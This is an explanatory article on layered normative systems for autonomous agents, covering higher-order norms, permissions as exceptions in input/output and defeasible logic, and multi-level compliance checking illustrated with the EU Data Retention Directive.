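# Layered normative systems for autonomous agents: local norms under other systems and a global authority

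## Norms, authorities and levels

In a layered normative system, several authorities issue rules for agents, and at least some of those authorities must follow rules from another authority. In law, for example, a city council passes bylaws under national law, and national law has to respect treaties. Computer scientists study the same structure for artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own actions, when many agents with different owners share a network.

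Boella and van der Torre give an example in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*. The owner of a server joins an online community whose contract obliges each member to open its computing resources to all the others. Another member then asks for access to the server. The owner has had bad experiences with this member and suspects that it will damage the machine, perhaps by flooding it until nobody else can use it. The owner has to decide whether to grant access.

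The user must follow both the owner's rules for the server and the community's rules for its members. The owner is the local authority. Because the owner controls the server, they can set terms for anyone who wants to use it, such as a ban on files larger than one gigabyte. The community is the global authority, and nobody in the example stands above it. It controls membership and has rules for everybody (members must not pass on their passwords, for example). It also has rules about the owner's rules, and these make the system layered. One of them is the contract clause on sharing, which limits what the owner may forbid.

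Both authorities get their position from other agents' dependence on them. The user depends on the owner for access, and everyone depends on the community for membership. Boella and van der Torre treat this kind of dependence as the precondition for issuing rules.

### The basic terms

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an agent to do something under certain conditions, such as "Members must not pass on their passwords." A normative system, or institution, is a set of norms with the means to interpret them, detect violations and respond. One example is the owner's access rules together with the server log and the owner's power to block an account. In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues point out that a working institution may also need other components, such as identity certificates and agents that enforce the norms.

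Researchers disagree about whether a normative system includes its agents. The logicians Andrew Jones and José Carmo defined a normative system as a set of agents whose interactions follow norms. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) found this too general, since a normative system does not contain the agents themselves. They also wanted the definition of a normative multi-agent system to include the agents' control over the norms, which the older definition left out. The distinction matters for layering because the server owner is both an agent under the community's norms and the source of norms for the user. An analysis that merges these roles can't describe an owner who breaks a community norm by imposing a rule on the user.

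Norms in the strict sense are regulative rules, which tell agents what to do. "Owners must open their servers to members" is an example. The philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative rules from constitutive rules, which give facts their institutional meaning and have the form "A counts as B in context C". In the scenario, "a certificate signed by the community counts as proof of membership when someone requests access" would be constitutive. King, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Automated multi-level governance compliance checking*, contrast constitutive rules with the rule that rain makes grass wet. A sprinkler can also make grass wet, but data can only be "personal data" if some rule makes it so. Likewise, inspecting network traffic can't reveal a "member" until a rule settles what counts as one, and until then the duty to admit members has nothing to apply to.

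Designers have two main ways to get agents to comply. Regimentation makes a violation impossible. For example, a server doesn't answer requests without a valid certificate. Enforcement allows the violation but responds to it, as when a server accepts an oversized file and the owner later finds it and suspends the account. According to Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, people commonly assume that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient. Policy makers like regimentation because agents make mistakes, but it also makes policy makers' own mistakes hard to correct. Some norms can't be regimented, such as the duty to return a library book within two weeks.

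As a middle way, the system can let the act through provisionally and undo it if a later check fails. Grossi and colleagues imagine a tax authority that waits three years to see whether an emigrant has really left, and cancels the consequences of leaving if the person has returned.

In the server scenario, the owner holds the machine, so it can regiment its rules against the user, but the community can't regiment its rules against the owner. Boella and van der Torre see no plausible way to secure respect for the global rules by constraining the architecture, so the community has to rely on incentives, such as temporarily excluding a defiant owner. The owner needs a reason to write rules that respect the community's, separate from the reason users need to respect the owner's rules.

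### Where the ideas come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which Georg Henrik von Wright founded in 1951. It appealed to computer scientists because it can describe behaviour that is illegal but still possible. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained in 1993 that system specifications often ruled such behaviour out, and so left open what should happen if it occurred. Around the same time, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws for artificial agents, a form of control that the agents internalise. Research on normative multi-agent systems drew on both traditions. A definition from its first workshop, in 2005, required that agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and that the normative systems specify how far agents may change them. Two years later, a second workshop shifted the emphasis to how agents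 create, communicate and enforce norms. Formal work on authorities that govern other authorities dates mostly from 2003 to 2017. Since then, large language models have replaced hand-written beliefs, goals and plans as the core of many new agents. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, worry that the people building these agents may neglect the older field's results. They also note that agents which coordinate in ordinary language face the ambiguity that formal languages were meant to reduce, a problem that also affects rules written in prose.

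### Why use more than one level

Boella and van der Torre give four reasons why large distributed systems don't rely on a single authority with a single rulebook, though that would be simpler. Administering everyone's resources centrally is a heavy burden and can interfere with the system's purpose. Local situations differ, and the local party is better placed to judge whether to accept a particular credential. Global rules become outdated. People routinely ignore policies that they think changed circumstances have made redundant, and new problems arise before a central body has written rules for them. Finally, owners don't want to give up power over their resources.

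These are arguments from design experience. Boella and van der Torre support some of them with observations from other computer scientists, but don't measure how much a central authority would cost or how quickly its rules would become outdated. Better technology would weaken some of the arguments more than others. Cheap automated administration would reduce the burden, and a central authority that could revise its rules every hour would have fewer outdated ones. The owner's reluctance would still matter, because the central authority needs the cooperation of whoever holds the machine as long as that is somebody else.

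A community also needs something in common. If every owner admits only the users it likes, the contract to share resources is worth little, and members can't plan around access that any owner may withdraw. A right to use the community's resources is effective only once their owners have granted it. The global authority therefore has to influence the local rules somehow, while leaving owners enough freedom that they still want to belong.

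In *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, King, Li and colleagues (2015) also worry that someone designing an institution for their own goals may write norms that violate the rights of the agents subject to them, or that clash with what neighbouring institutions are doing. They propose a higher institution that constrains the lower one but otherwise follows subsidiarity, the principle that what can be decided locally should be. In the server case, the community would require access for members and let the owner decide file sizes.

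### What "layered" can mean

Researchers use the word, and its relatives "hierarchical" and "multi-level", for arrangements that work quite differently.

One arrangement ranks authorities inside a single normative system. All the norms go into one pool, and the issuer's rank helps determine which of them prevail. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin illustrated this with a story that Grossi and colleagues retell. King Rex appoints a Minister with legislative power. The Minister's commands are as binding as Rex's own, but the Minister lacks the competence (valid power) to change Rex's commands and permissions. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays. When the Minister then prohibits hunting for the whole week, hunting on Saturday remains permitted. If the community ranked above the server owner in this way, the user would be free to enter despite the owner's ban.

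Another arrangement keeps the institutions separate and lets one govern the other. In the framework of King and colleagues, a first-tier institution imposes norms on agents, a second-tier institution imposes norms on the norms of the first tier, and so on upwards. Each tier governs only the tier directly below it. In their worked example, a phone owner supplies photographs of storm damage under a contract that obliges them to reveal their location on request. The phone owner's own policy prohibits any such contract from imposing that obligation while they are somewhere sensitive. This policy is a higher-order norm, meaning a norm about norms, because it restricts what the contract can require without forbidding the phone owner to reveal the location.

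In the server scenario, the community's clause is addressed to the owner and concerns what the owner may forbid. The owner's ban can therefore be in force against the user while the owner is in breach towards the community. This doesn't happen with Rex and the Minister, because the two authorities' norms belong to a single set and the Saturday prohibition no longer applies.

Separate systems of equal rank can also bind the same agent. Suppose the server owner also belongs to a second community, whose contract forbids opening the server to outsiders, and the user belongs only to the first. Either community can expel the owner, and neither has authority over the other, so there is no higher rule to appeal to. Boella and colleagues raised the closely related question of how one system can authorise access in another in 2006.

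A higher-level norm does not always prevail, either. Fornara and colleagues describe electronic contracts that can inherit norms from a wider context. A framework agreement between two firms, for instance, supplies background norms for the individual orders placed under it. The narrower contract can override any norm it inherits. These norms are modelled on the default rules of contract law, which apply when the parties have agreed nothing else, and are meant to make contracting easier. If a community's rule were only a default, the distrustful owner could opt out of it, so a designer has to state whether each rule is a default or mandatory.

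### When a local rule oversteps

Suppose the owner writes a rule that denies this user access, but the community's contract requires access for all members. This conflict can end in three ways, with very different results for the user and the owner.

The owner may be unable to issue the rule at all. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, separates how an authority *should* design its rules from how and when it *can* enact them. A government should respect human rights charters but can break them. However, it can only enact a law by following its own law-making procedure, and a text that skips the procedure is not a law. In King's account, constitutive rules define what counts as enacting a change, such as a vote. A check on content can also stop a rule from being enacted if it comes early enough. The phone owner in the storm-damage example rejects any contract that breaks their policy, so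 the obligation never binds anyone. For the server, the community might apply regimentation to rule-making by requiring owners to register every access rule through its software, which would refuse this one.

The rule may also be void, meaning that the owner issues it properly but it has no force because of its content, like the Minister's ban on Saturday hunting. In practice, somebody often has to declare the rule void first, which can take a long time. The European Union's 2006 Data Retention Directive required communications providers to store data about people's calls and messages. King and colleagues recount how the European Court of Justice annulled it in 2014 for violating the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. By then, the United Kingdom had had regulations under the directive for five years.

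If the rule against the distrusted user were void, the owner would still control the machine and could ignore the user's request. But if the user did get in, it would have broken no valid rule, so the owner would have no grounds to treat it as a violator or sanction it.

In the third case, the local rule stands and the user stays locked out, but the community penalises the owner who issued the rule. Boella and van der Torre build their scenario this way. They describe the user as *entitled* to access, meaning that the community obliges the owner to permit it whatever the local rule may be. An entitled user can still be refused, because the sanction is meant to change the owner's mind and does not itself give the user access to the server.

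Whether a higher level voids bad rules or punishes those who make them can vary from one step of a hierarchy to the next. The Data Retention Directive lost its force because it broke the Charter above it. The same directive bound the member states below it through the threat of fines, and the UK wrote its regulations to avoid one. In a system with more than two levels, each step therefore has to be examined separately.

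The higher authority's options at a given step depend on what it controls. Compulsory registration only works if owners have no other way to put a rule into effect, and a penalty only works if the owner minds it. King and colleagues accept that designers will sometimes keep a prohibited norm because its benefits outweigh the consequences of non-compliance. The server owner may reason the same way, since a few weeks' exclusion from the community could well be less harmful to the owner than a wrecked machine.

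## How a higher authority limits what a lower one may enact

A higher authority can limit a lower one by permitting an action. In Bulygin's story, King Rex's permission to hunt on Saturdays remains in force despite the Minister's later ban. The permission changed nothing when Rex gave it, because nobody had forbidden hunting, and some theorists have denied that permissions of this kind matter.

### Permitting what nobody has forbidden

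Sceptics about permissive norms are right when there are only two players. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) starts from a game between a master and a slave that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1979. The master's commands prohibit some of the slave's possible actions, and Lewis called the rest the sphere of permissibility. Actions in the sphere are permitted just because no command excludes them, which von Wright called weak permission. Strong permission requires a norm that explicitly permits the act, and Lewis's game doesn't need it. If the master tells the slave that he may rest on Sunday, he either withdraws part of an earlier command or changes nothing.

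The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio thought that the function of permissive norms was to abolish earlier imperatives or make exceptions to current ones. On his account, a permission therefore presupposes an imperative.

In 1986 Bulygin added a third party, a Minister who can also issue commands. Rex then has a reason to permit hunting before anyone has banned it, because the permission settles what happens if the Minister tries to ban it. Bulygin concluded that permitting an act which nobody has prohibited is "not at all pointless". Rex could instead wait and repeal any ban he disliked, but he would then have to read everything the Minister issued, and he appointed a Minister because he was tired of governing alone. Hunters would also have to obey a ban until he repealed it.

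### Permissions to make rules

Rex addresses his permission to hunters, but he could also tell the Minister what the Minister may enact. *Norms of Higher Order* (von Wright, 1963) analyses such norms. A first-order norm concerns an ordinary act such as hunting. A second-order norm concerns issuing or cancelling first-order norms, a third-order norm concerns issuing or cancelling second-order norms, and so on. Someone who issues a norm under a higher-order norm acts as a sub-authority. If no higher-order norm covers the act of issuing, the issuer acts as sovereign. The same person can act in both roles. For example, a judge is a sub-authority when he sentences a thief and usually a sovereign when he sends his children to bed.

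Von Wright was most interested in higher-order permissions, which he called competence norms. These let an authority issue norms with a certain content. He held that only a permission can delegate power, because having power includes being free not to use it. A Minister under orders to enact a particular ban therefore has no power in this sense. Superiors often combine permissions with orders. For example, city magistrates may have the right to choose the speed limits and parking rules but also be required to set some.

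A delegation may also leave matters unmentioned. For ordinary acts, people naturally assume that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The reverse assumption, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, leads to a contradiction, since a person with no explicit permission either to hunt or to refrain from hunting would be forbidden to do either. For rule-making, von Wright found the reverse assumption more natural, so that a sub-authority may issue only the norms it has permission to issue. The sovereign has to be exempt, or enacting this principle would itself be forbidden. He left open whether this is a reasonable view of subordinate authorities. A designer has to choose, by giving the server owner either a list of the rules it may write or a list of the rules it may not.

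Suppose Rex forbids the Minister to ban Saturday hunting, and the Minister does it anyway. Von Wright calls the ban invalid because a higher-order norm prohibited the Minister from issuing it, but an invalid norm can still be in force. Rex may prosecute the Minister and try to undo the ban, but it applies to the hunters until he succeeds. He may fail, and if he gives up, his prohibition ceases to exist and the Minister's ban becomes a sovereign norm. In Bulygin's story, by contrast, the ban has no effect on Saturdays from the start.

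Von Wright also asked whether Rex could let one minister order a hunt and another forbid it, a question he found very puzzling. His answer depends on what a permission is. If Rex merely promises to leave each minister in peace, he doesn't contradict himself. But if he grants the first minister a *right* to order the hunt, he prohibits others from interfering, and the second minister would interfere by forbidding it. So Rex can't consistently grant both rights. Von Wright decided to count competence norms as rights, because only then do all the sub-authorities transmit a single will. This is partly a decision about terminology, though. Rex could still carelessly tell two ministers things that can't both be rights, and a usable method has to handle that case.

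### Norms as pairs

Von Wright kept this discussion informal because his formal theory left out who issues a norm and to whom. Boella and van der Torre treated the subject formally in 2003 and 2008, using input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre (2003) explain from the basics in *What is Input/Output Logic?*

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false, and norms are neither. People can obey or break a norm such as "don't hunt", or judge it by other norms, but it makes no sense to call it false. Input/output logic therefore keeps norms out of its formulas and writes each one as a pair, (condition, content). The Minister's ban is the pair (always, don't hunt). It belongs to a set G of obligations, since a prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Rex's permission is the pair (Saturday, hunt) and belongs to a separate set P of permissions.

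To find out what a set of obligations requires in some situation, one starts with the facts, called the input, and adds everything that follows from them logically. Next one collects the content of every norm whose condition is among these statements. Finally one adds everything that follows from the collected contents. In symbols:

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Here A is the input, Cn(A) is everything that follows from A, and G(Cn(A)) is the set of contents of the norms that Cn(A) triggers. If it is a rainy Saturday and there is a norm (Saturday, shut and lock the gate), the output includes "shut the gate". It doesn't include "it is raining", because a fact isn't automatically something that ought to be true. Makinson and van der Torre call this operation simple-minded output. Stronger versions allow reasoning by cases or the reuse of outputs as inputs, but the hunting example doesn't require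 them.

Norms can conflict once somebody has broken one of them. Makinson and van der Torre use an example in which a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the formula outputs a fence and a sign, but also no fence and no dog. To avoid this, they look for maximal sets of norms, whose output is consistent with the input but would become inconsistent if any omitted norm were added. Together these sets form the "maxfamily". The cottage has only one maximal set, which contains just the second norm, so the cottage needs a fence and a sign.

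### Permission as exception

This method uses only obligations to determine what to drop, so a permission can't create an exception. Hansen and van der Torre show the problem with three rules from criminal law: killing is forbidden, killing in self-defence is permitted, and killing a policeman is forbidden even in self-defence. Under this method, killing is still forbidden when someone acts in self-defence against an attacker who isn't a policeman.

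Boella and van der Torre put obligations and permissions into one pool, where a permission can push an obligation out. Their construction works like this:

1. Form sets that contain some of the obligations and some of the permissions. A set passes if its obligations have an output consistent with the input, both on their own and together with any one of its permissions. Keep the maximal sets.
2. Among the maximal sets, keep the preferred ones.
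3. The obligations in a preferred set determine what is obligatory now. The same obligations, with at most one of the permissions added, determine what is permitted.

The test adds permissions one at a time because people can't always use them together. Rex might permit hunting with guns and permit hunting with dogs, but forbid hunting with both at once. These three norms are compatible, but they would look contradictory if the test combined all the permissions.

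The second step needs a way to compare whole sets of norms. Carlos Alchourrón and Makinson studied this problem in 1981. They defined a hierarchy of regulations as a non-empty set of propositions with a partial ordering, so some pairs may have no ranking. A judge needs to compare sets of regulations, so the ordering of single regulations has to yield some ordering of sets. In Hansen and van der Torre's version, A ≤ B means that set B is *at least as preferred as* set A. This holds if, for every norm that A has and B lacks, B has some norm that A lacks and that ranks at least as high. One permission from Rex therefore outweighs any number of bans from the Minister.

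For the hunting example, the ranking puts Rex's permission above the Minister's ban. The results are as follows.

| | Saturday | Weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty sets that pass | {ban}, {permission} | {ban}, {permission}, {ban, permission} |
| Maximal sets | {ban}, {permission} | {ban, permission} |
| Preferred set | {permission} | {ban, permission} |
| Obligation | none | don't hunt |
| Hunting strongly permitted? | yes | no |

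On Saturday, the ban and the permission together would yield both "hunt" and "don't hunt", so no set that passes can contain both norms. That leaves two maximal sets, and the ranking selects the one with Rex's permission. The preferred set contains no obligations, so nothing forbids hunting, and the permission makes it strongly permitted. On a weekday, the condition of Rex's permission isn't met, so the permission adds nothing to the output and conflicts with nothing. Both norms are therefore kept, and the ban applies.

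The construction keeps the Minister's ban and applies it on every day except Saturday. The definitions contain no dates, so Rex's permission has the same effect whether he issues it before or after the ban. Bobbio's exceptions to existing commands and Bulygin's protection against future ones are therefore the same mechanism.

The criminal-law example also works if the permission to kill in self-defence ranks above the general prohibition and the rule about policemen ranks above the permission. In ordinary self-defence, the preferred set drops the general prohibition. When the attacker is a policeman, the permission clashes with both prohibitions, and the preferred set drops the permission because the rule about policemen outranks it. The same parliament could have enacted all three rules, so the ranking needn't come from a hierarchy of authorities.

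### Competence and norms that seem to do nothing

To model Rex and his Minister properly, Boella and van der Torre assign each norm to the authority that issued it and rank the authorities. The ranking of norms *reflects* the ranking of authorities if every norm of a lower authority ranks below every norm of a higher one. This is *lex superior*, the principle that the higher authority's norm prevails. The condition does not determine how two norms issued by the same authority compare.

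Each authority has a competence, which is a set of propositions. A normative system respects competence if the content of every obligation and permission falls within the competence of the authority that issued it. A server owner's competence might cover file sizes and access to the server but not what members do on other people's machines.

The competence test is fairly coarse. It depends on a norm's content but not its condition, so a Minister who has the competence to forbid hunting can forbid it on any day. It also can't give him the power to permit hunting without the power to require it, since the content is "hunt" in both cases. Rex's Saturday permission removes the Minister's control over hunting on that day only, which the competence test alone can't do.

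Boella and van der Torre distinguish two kinds of redundancy to explain why a permission that seems to have no effect may still matter. A norm is *weakly redundant* if removing it from the system changes no obligation in any situation. It is *strongly redundant* if it stays weakly redundant whatever norms anyone adds later, with whatever priority, as long as the old norms keep their ranking among themselves. Before the Minister acts, nothing forbids hunting, with or without Rex's permission, so the permission is weakly redundant. After the ban, removing the permission would make Saturday hunting forbidden, so the permission was never strongly redundant. A second copy of the permission with the same rank would be strongly redundant, because the original already has the same effect. Hansen and van der Torre say that strongly redundant norms are, roughly, those that the logic already derives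 from the others.

If the Minister had no competence over hunting, he could not issue a valid ban, so the permission could have an effect only against a later, weaker norm from Rex himself. Anyone tidying up a rulebook should therefore check who else can make rules before deleting permissions that seem to have no effect. For example, the server community might have a rule that members may use one another's machines, written before any owner had refused anyone. That rule could be the only thing that makes a later refusal ineffective.

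### Why the earlier notion of permission fell short

Makinson and van der Torre already had a notion close to what Rex needs, which they call backward permission, or prohibition immunity. It is meant for legislators who are considering a new ban. If the ban would forbid something that the code permits, explicitly or by implication, the ban is inadmissible and the act is immune from it.

The Minister's proposal fails this test, as it should, because a ban for the whole week forbids hunting on Saturday. But the test rejects the entire ban, while in Bulygin's story the ban fails only on Saturday and holds on the other six days. Prohibition immunity also doesn't help once a legislator has ignored the warning, which is the case that matters in a system with several authorities.

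Forward permission, the other notion of strong permission, is meant for citizens who want to know what they may do now. It treats one explicit permission as if it were an obligation, adds it to the real obligations and counts whatever follows as permitted. With the Minister's ban and Rex's permission both in the code, this yields both "hunt" and "don't hunt" on Saturdays. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the definition then permits any action, including arson.

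Backward permission works as a stricter kind of weak permission only in codes that are *cross-coherent*, meaning that no obligation forbids what a permission allows under a condition that could occur. An exception is a permission that violates cross-coherence, so Boella and van der Torre needed a notion of permission that removes the obligation instead of coexisting with it.

### What the construction takes for granted

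The hunting example has a clear answer because Rex is known to outrank the Minister. Without that ranking, both maximal sets survive on Saturday, one with the ban and one without it. Makinson and van der Torre ask whether one should then keep only what all the outputs share, combine them or choose one. An agent that keeps only what they share may hunt, while one that combines them has to stay at home. The logic doesn't determine which policy is right, but a program acting for a hunter would need one chosen before Saturday.

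The highest authority's own norms must also be consistent. If Rex both permits and forbids Saturday hunting, ranking the authorities does not resolve the conflict, because both norms are his. Lawyers would often say that the later norm prevails, but the definitions contain no dates, so somebody has to write that principle into the ranking by hand. A deeper difficulty, raised by von Wright's successful usurper, is that the ranking of authorities can result from a struggle between them. The construction takes the ranking as given and cannot revise it when the Minister wins.

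Makinson and van der Torre admit that their maximal sets also depend heavily on how the norms are worded, and Boella and van der Torre's construction has the same problem. Suppose the Minister issues a single norm that forbids both hunting and fishing. On Saturday it conflicts with Rex's permission and is dropped entirely, so people may fish as well, even though Rex never mentioned fishing. If the Minister had issued two separate bans, the one on fishing would have survived. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting every norm into its smallest parts beforehand, but they say that this "looks suspiciously like hacking" and doubt that it works in more complex cases. Until there is a better remedy, it is safer for lower authorities to forbid each activity in a separate norm.

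A program that monitors for violations can also miss one if its input includes the act it is checking. Suppose someone hunts on a Tuesday and the monitor includes the hunting in the input. The ban's output, "don't hunt", then contradicts the input, so the construction drops the ban and the monitor finds no prohibition. Dropping a norm that contradicts the input makes sense when deciding what to do about a dog that is there to stay. To detect a violation, the monitor needs to enter only the day, work out the obligations and compare them with what the hunter did.

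### What later work settles

Hansen and van der Torre noted in 2008 that nobody had yet studied the proof theory of this kind of permission, meaning the rules for deriving it. Hansen later developed the notion further, and Audun Stolpe studied permission as derogation. *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) is the most systematic recent treatment. It extends weak and strong permission to a family of input/output logics and proves characterisation results that match the definition of strong permission with rules of derivation. It also studies logics with a consistency check, in which a clash like the one between Rex and the Minister doesn't make every act permissible. Finally, it uses permissions to explain why something is *not* obligatory, which is harder than explaining why something is, because one can't just point to a norm that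 requires it.

Olszewski and colleagues define an obligation with exceptions more simply than Boella and van der Torre do. An act is obligatory if it follows from the obligations and no strong permission conflicts with it. This handles Rex's Saturday, but the definition has no ranking, so a permission from the Minister would defeat a prohibition from Rex, and the permission to kill in self-defence would defeat the rule that protects policemen. They set aside hierarchies, priorities, dynamic permissions and the families of outputs that Boella and van der Torre's construction relies on, leaving them all for further research. Their results therefore don't fill the gap that Hansen and van der Torre pointed out.

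Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, instead use a logic in which a rule's conclusion holds unless a conflicting rule defeats it, and the designer can state which rule is stronger. For example, a 2009 Australian law forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. They write the prohibition as one rule and the permission for licence holders as another, stronger one. A permissive rule can also list acts in order of preference, so that if the system forbids the first, the next becomes permitted. Rex could use such a rule to permit hunting and, if a valid ban blocks it, fishing.

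When the ranking is missing, their logic derives neither of two conflicting obligations. If one rule keeps vehicles out of a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither is stronger, then both entering and staying out count as weakly permitted. By the same reasoning, a hunter who didn't know whether Rex outranked the Minister would be free to hunt.

Governatori and colleagues also prove that their method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook. A direct search through Boella and van der Torre's sets would be much slower, since 20 norms can form more than a million sets. The method is faster partly because it uses a simpler language, in which a rule's conclusion can't be an arbitrary logical formula. This language is enough for the hunting ban and many server access rules.

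## Checking local rules against more abstract higher rules

Rex's permission and the Minister's ban both mention hunting, so a program can easily detect the conflict. But higher rules are often much vaguer than the rules below them. Suppose the server community requires owners to treat members fairly, and one owner bans files larger than one gigabyte. These rules have no terms in common, and logic can't show whether the ban is fair until somebody defines what fairness means for file sizes.

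The EU Charter is more abstract than the Data Retention Directive, which violated it. The Charter requires fair processing of personal data, while the directive made member states require the storage of metadata, such as the time and place of a call, for between 6 and 24 months. Courts connect such rules by interpretation. If storing metadata is a way of storing personal data, and storing personal data without consent is unfair, then a law that requires storing metadata without consent conflicts with the Charter.

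In his thesis, King turned this kind of reasoning into a formal method. The method extends the hierarchy of institutions that King and colleagues set out in 2015, in which level 1 is the lowest.

### Duties to impose duties

An obligation in this framework is written as obl(aim, deadline). Agents meet it if the aim happens before the deadline or at the same moment, and breach it if the deadline comes first. They breach a prohibition, pro(aim, deadline), if the aim happens before the deadline. A duty to pay before leaving is therefore the same as a ban on leaving before paying. There are also two special deadlines, "now" and "never", so pro(unfair data processing, never) is a permanent ban.

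The aim can itself be an obligation or a prohibition, which is how the framework expresses higher-order norms. The directive's main demand on the UK becomes:

obl(obl(store metadata, now), now)

The inner obligation falls on the phone company. The outer one falls on the UK, which must put the company under that duty immediately.

The researchers also considered writing norms as evaluations, such as "storing metadata counts as good" or "storing metadata counts as a violation". This works well for ordinary conduct, since a program can check what an agent did and label it. It is awkward for higher rules that judge other rules. Such a rule would have to read something like "the rule that storing metadata counts as good is itself bad, if its conditions are compatible with the user not having consented". To apply it, the program would need to compare the conditions of two rules, which is a different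 and harder task than checking what an agent did.

If norms create obligations instead, the program can treat those obligations as facts about the current situation. It then checks for forbidden obligations just as it checks for forbidden acts, and this procedure works at every level.

The check therefore applies to the duties a rulebook produces, however its rules are worded. An owner can't get around the community's ban on a demand by splitting the demand across three clauses. But the program detects a bad rule only when the rule produces a duty in a situation that someone has tested.

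A lower institution can still impose a norm that breaches a higher rule. The researchers want higher levels to guide the design of lower institutions because legislators are autonomous, and regimenting their decisions may be impossible. Guidance also fits subsidiarity. The directive let each state pick a retention period within the limits, and an abstract higher rule leaves even more room because designers can comply with it in many ways.

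### How a concrete duty becomes an abstract one

King and colleagues built their system on InstAL, an existing language for describing institutions. In the extended version, each institution starts with some facts and norms, and then applies three kinds of rules as events occur:

- Event rules say that one event counts as another. Storing someone's personal data counts as non-consensual processing if that person hasn't consented.
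- Change rules start or end a lasting fact or norm. When Ada, a phone user, signs a form, the fact "Ada has consented" begins. When she makes a call, her phone company's duty to store the metadata begins.
- Derivation rules say that one fact or norm counts as another fact for as long as it lasts. A duty to process data without consent counts as unfair data processing.

An institution can also ignore events that nobody had the power to bring about. For example, UK law recognises storage by a company in the UK but not by a company elsewhere.

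After every event, the system updates all the institutions. It then copies the obligations and prohibitions of each lower institution into the one that governs it, and reinterprets the copies using the higher institution's constitutive rules. For example, if storing metadata counts as storing personal data, a duty to store metadata becomes a duty to store personal data. The system repeats this until it can derive nothing more, and then checks the results against the higher institution's own norms. The reinterpretations last only as long as the circumstances that support them, so whether a local rule complies can change over time.

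Prohibitions need different treatment from obligations. Suppose that storing metadata and storing the content of messages both count as storing personal data. A company that must do either one must store personal data. But a company that is forbidden to store metadata may still be allowed to store content, and so to store personal data. The system therefore derives a ban on the abstract action only if the lower institution prohibits every concrete way of doing it.

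This inference is legitimate because data can only become personal in the ways that the institution's constitutive rules list. If a legislator adds a new kind of personal data to the list, a set of bans that used to cover every kind no longer does. The researchers therefore recommend writing the ban at the abstract level from the start.

Philosophers have a general objection to swapping terms in this way. John may believe that King Arthur slew Sir Lancelot, and Lancelot may never have existed, but it doesn't follow that John believes Arthur slew someone who never existed. The same might hold for duties. A legislature that requires the storage of metadata may not have meant to require the storage of personal data, even if metadata counts as personal data. The researchers set the problem aside by assuming that whoever adopts a constitutive rule also means it to apply inside obligations.

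The assumption is easier to accept when checking compliance than when inferring what a legislator intended. In a compliance check, local rules are reinterpreted using the higher institution's rules. Otherwise, a legislature could avoid a charter of rights by denying that metadata is personal.

### The data retention case

The researchers tested the method with the Charter at level 3, the directive at level 2 and the UK's regulations at level 1. They ran the model on a sequence of invented events. Ada makes a call, her phone company stores the metadata, and a police officer, Charles, requests it. Ada then signs a consent form and makes another call, and the company stores that metadata too. Later events change the rules on where companies may store data and what kinds they may store.

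The UK passes every check against the directive. When Ada calls, the directive obliges the UK to impose a duty to store her metadata, and the UK does so. The UK's retention period is between 6 and 24 months, which counts in the model as meeting the directive's range. The directive also requires a ban on storing the content of communications. UK law in the model has a separate ban on storing each kind of content, including voice recordings and email subjects, and together these count as the required ban.

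The directive itself fails against the Charter. The reasoning for unfair processing runs as follows:

1. Ada's call triggers the directive's demand that the UK oblige her company to store the metadata. The system copies this demand into the Charter's institution.
2. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data, so the directive demands a duty to store personal data.
3. Ada hasn't consented, so it demands a duty to process her data without consent.
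4. A duty to process data without consent counts as unfair data processing, so the directive demands unfair data processing.
5. Demanding unfair data processing also counts as unfair data processing, which the Charter prohibits.

Steps 4 and 5 go beyond the general method because the Charter, as modelled, has no higher-order norms. It bans unfair processing, but a legislature that orders others to store data isn't processing any itself. The researchers therefore add constitutive rules under which ordering unfair processing counts as unfair processing. Without these rules, the program's output would show that the directive requires something unfair but report no breach.

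The model finds three other breaches by similar reasoning:

| What the Charter prohibits | What counts as a case of it in the model | First call, no consent | Second call, with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair data processing | A duty to store personal data without consent | breach | no breach |
| Disrespect for privacy | A duty to store personal data | breach | breach |
| Unprotected data | A duty to store personal data that is not anonymous | breach | breach |
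| Regulation outside the control of an independent authority | A duty to store data, without a ban on storage outside the EU | breach | breach |

The last of these breaches also disappears once an official bans all storage outside the EU. An earlier ban on storage in New Zealand isn't enough, because the company could use other countries.

The UK regulations can satisfy the directive while the directive violates the Charter because each check compares rules only with those one level up. The model contains no link from the UK regulations to the Charter, so it does not check whether the UK also breaches the Charter. The definitions would allow such a link, and with it the UK's duty to store Ada's metadata would count as unfair processing by the same rules. Compliance with the level directly above is therefore weak evidence that a rule is acceptable overall.

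A lower institution can also have more than one institution above it. In several countries, the directive ran into trouble with national constitutions.

The run also contains a loophole. After the second call, Ada agrees to the storage of her voice recordings, and the model's UK law lifts that part of its ban on content. The directive required a ban on all content, and the UK's separate bans no longer add up to one. The program still reports no breach, because a duty in this framework ends once somebody has met it, and the UK met this one at the start. A designer who wants a lower authority to keep a rule in place has to write a duty that renews itself.

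### Checking the model against the law

The researchers describe the UK's retention period as 13 months. *The Data Retention (EC Directive) Regulations 2009* (2009) requires 12 months from the date of the communication, and an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *internet data to be stored from today*, gives the same figure. The extra month probably comes from the rules on deletion. Companies had to destroy the data at the end of the period but could do so in monthly batches, so some data could survive for almost 13 months. The version the researchers ran on a computer fits this reading, since it bans deletion before 12 months and requires it before 13. Both figures are well inside the directive's range, so the mistake doesn't affect the result.

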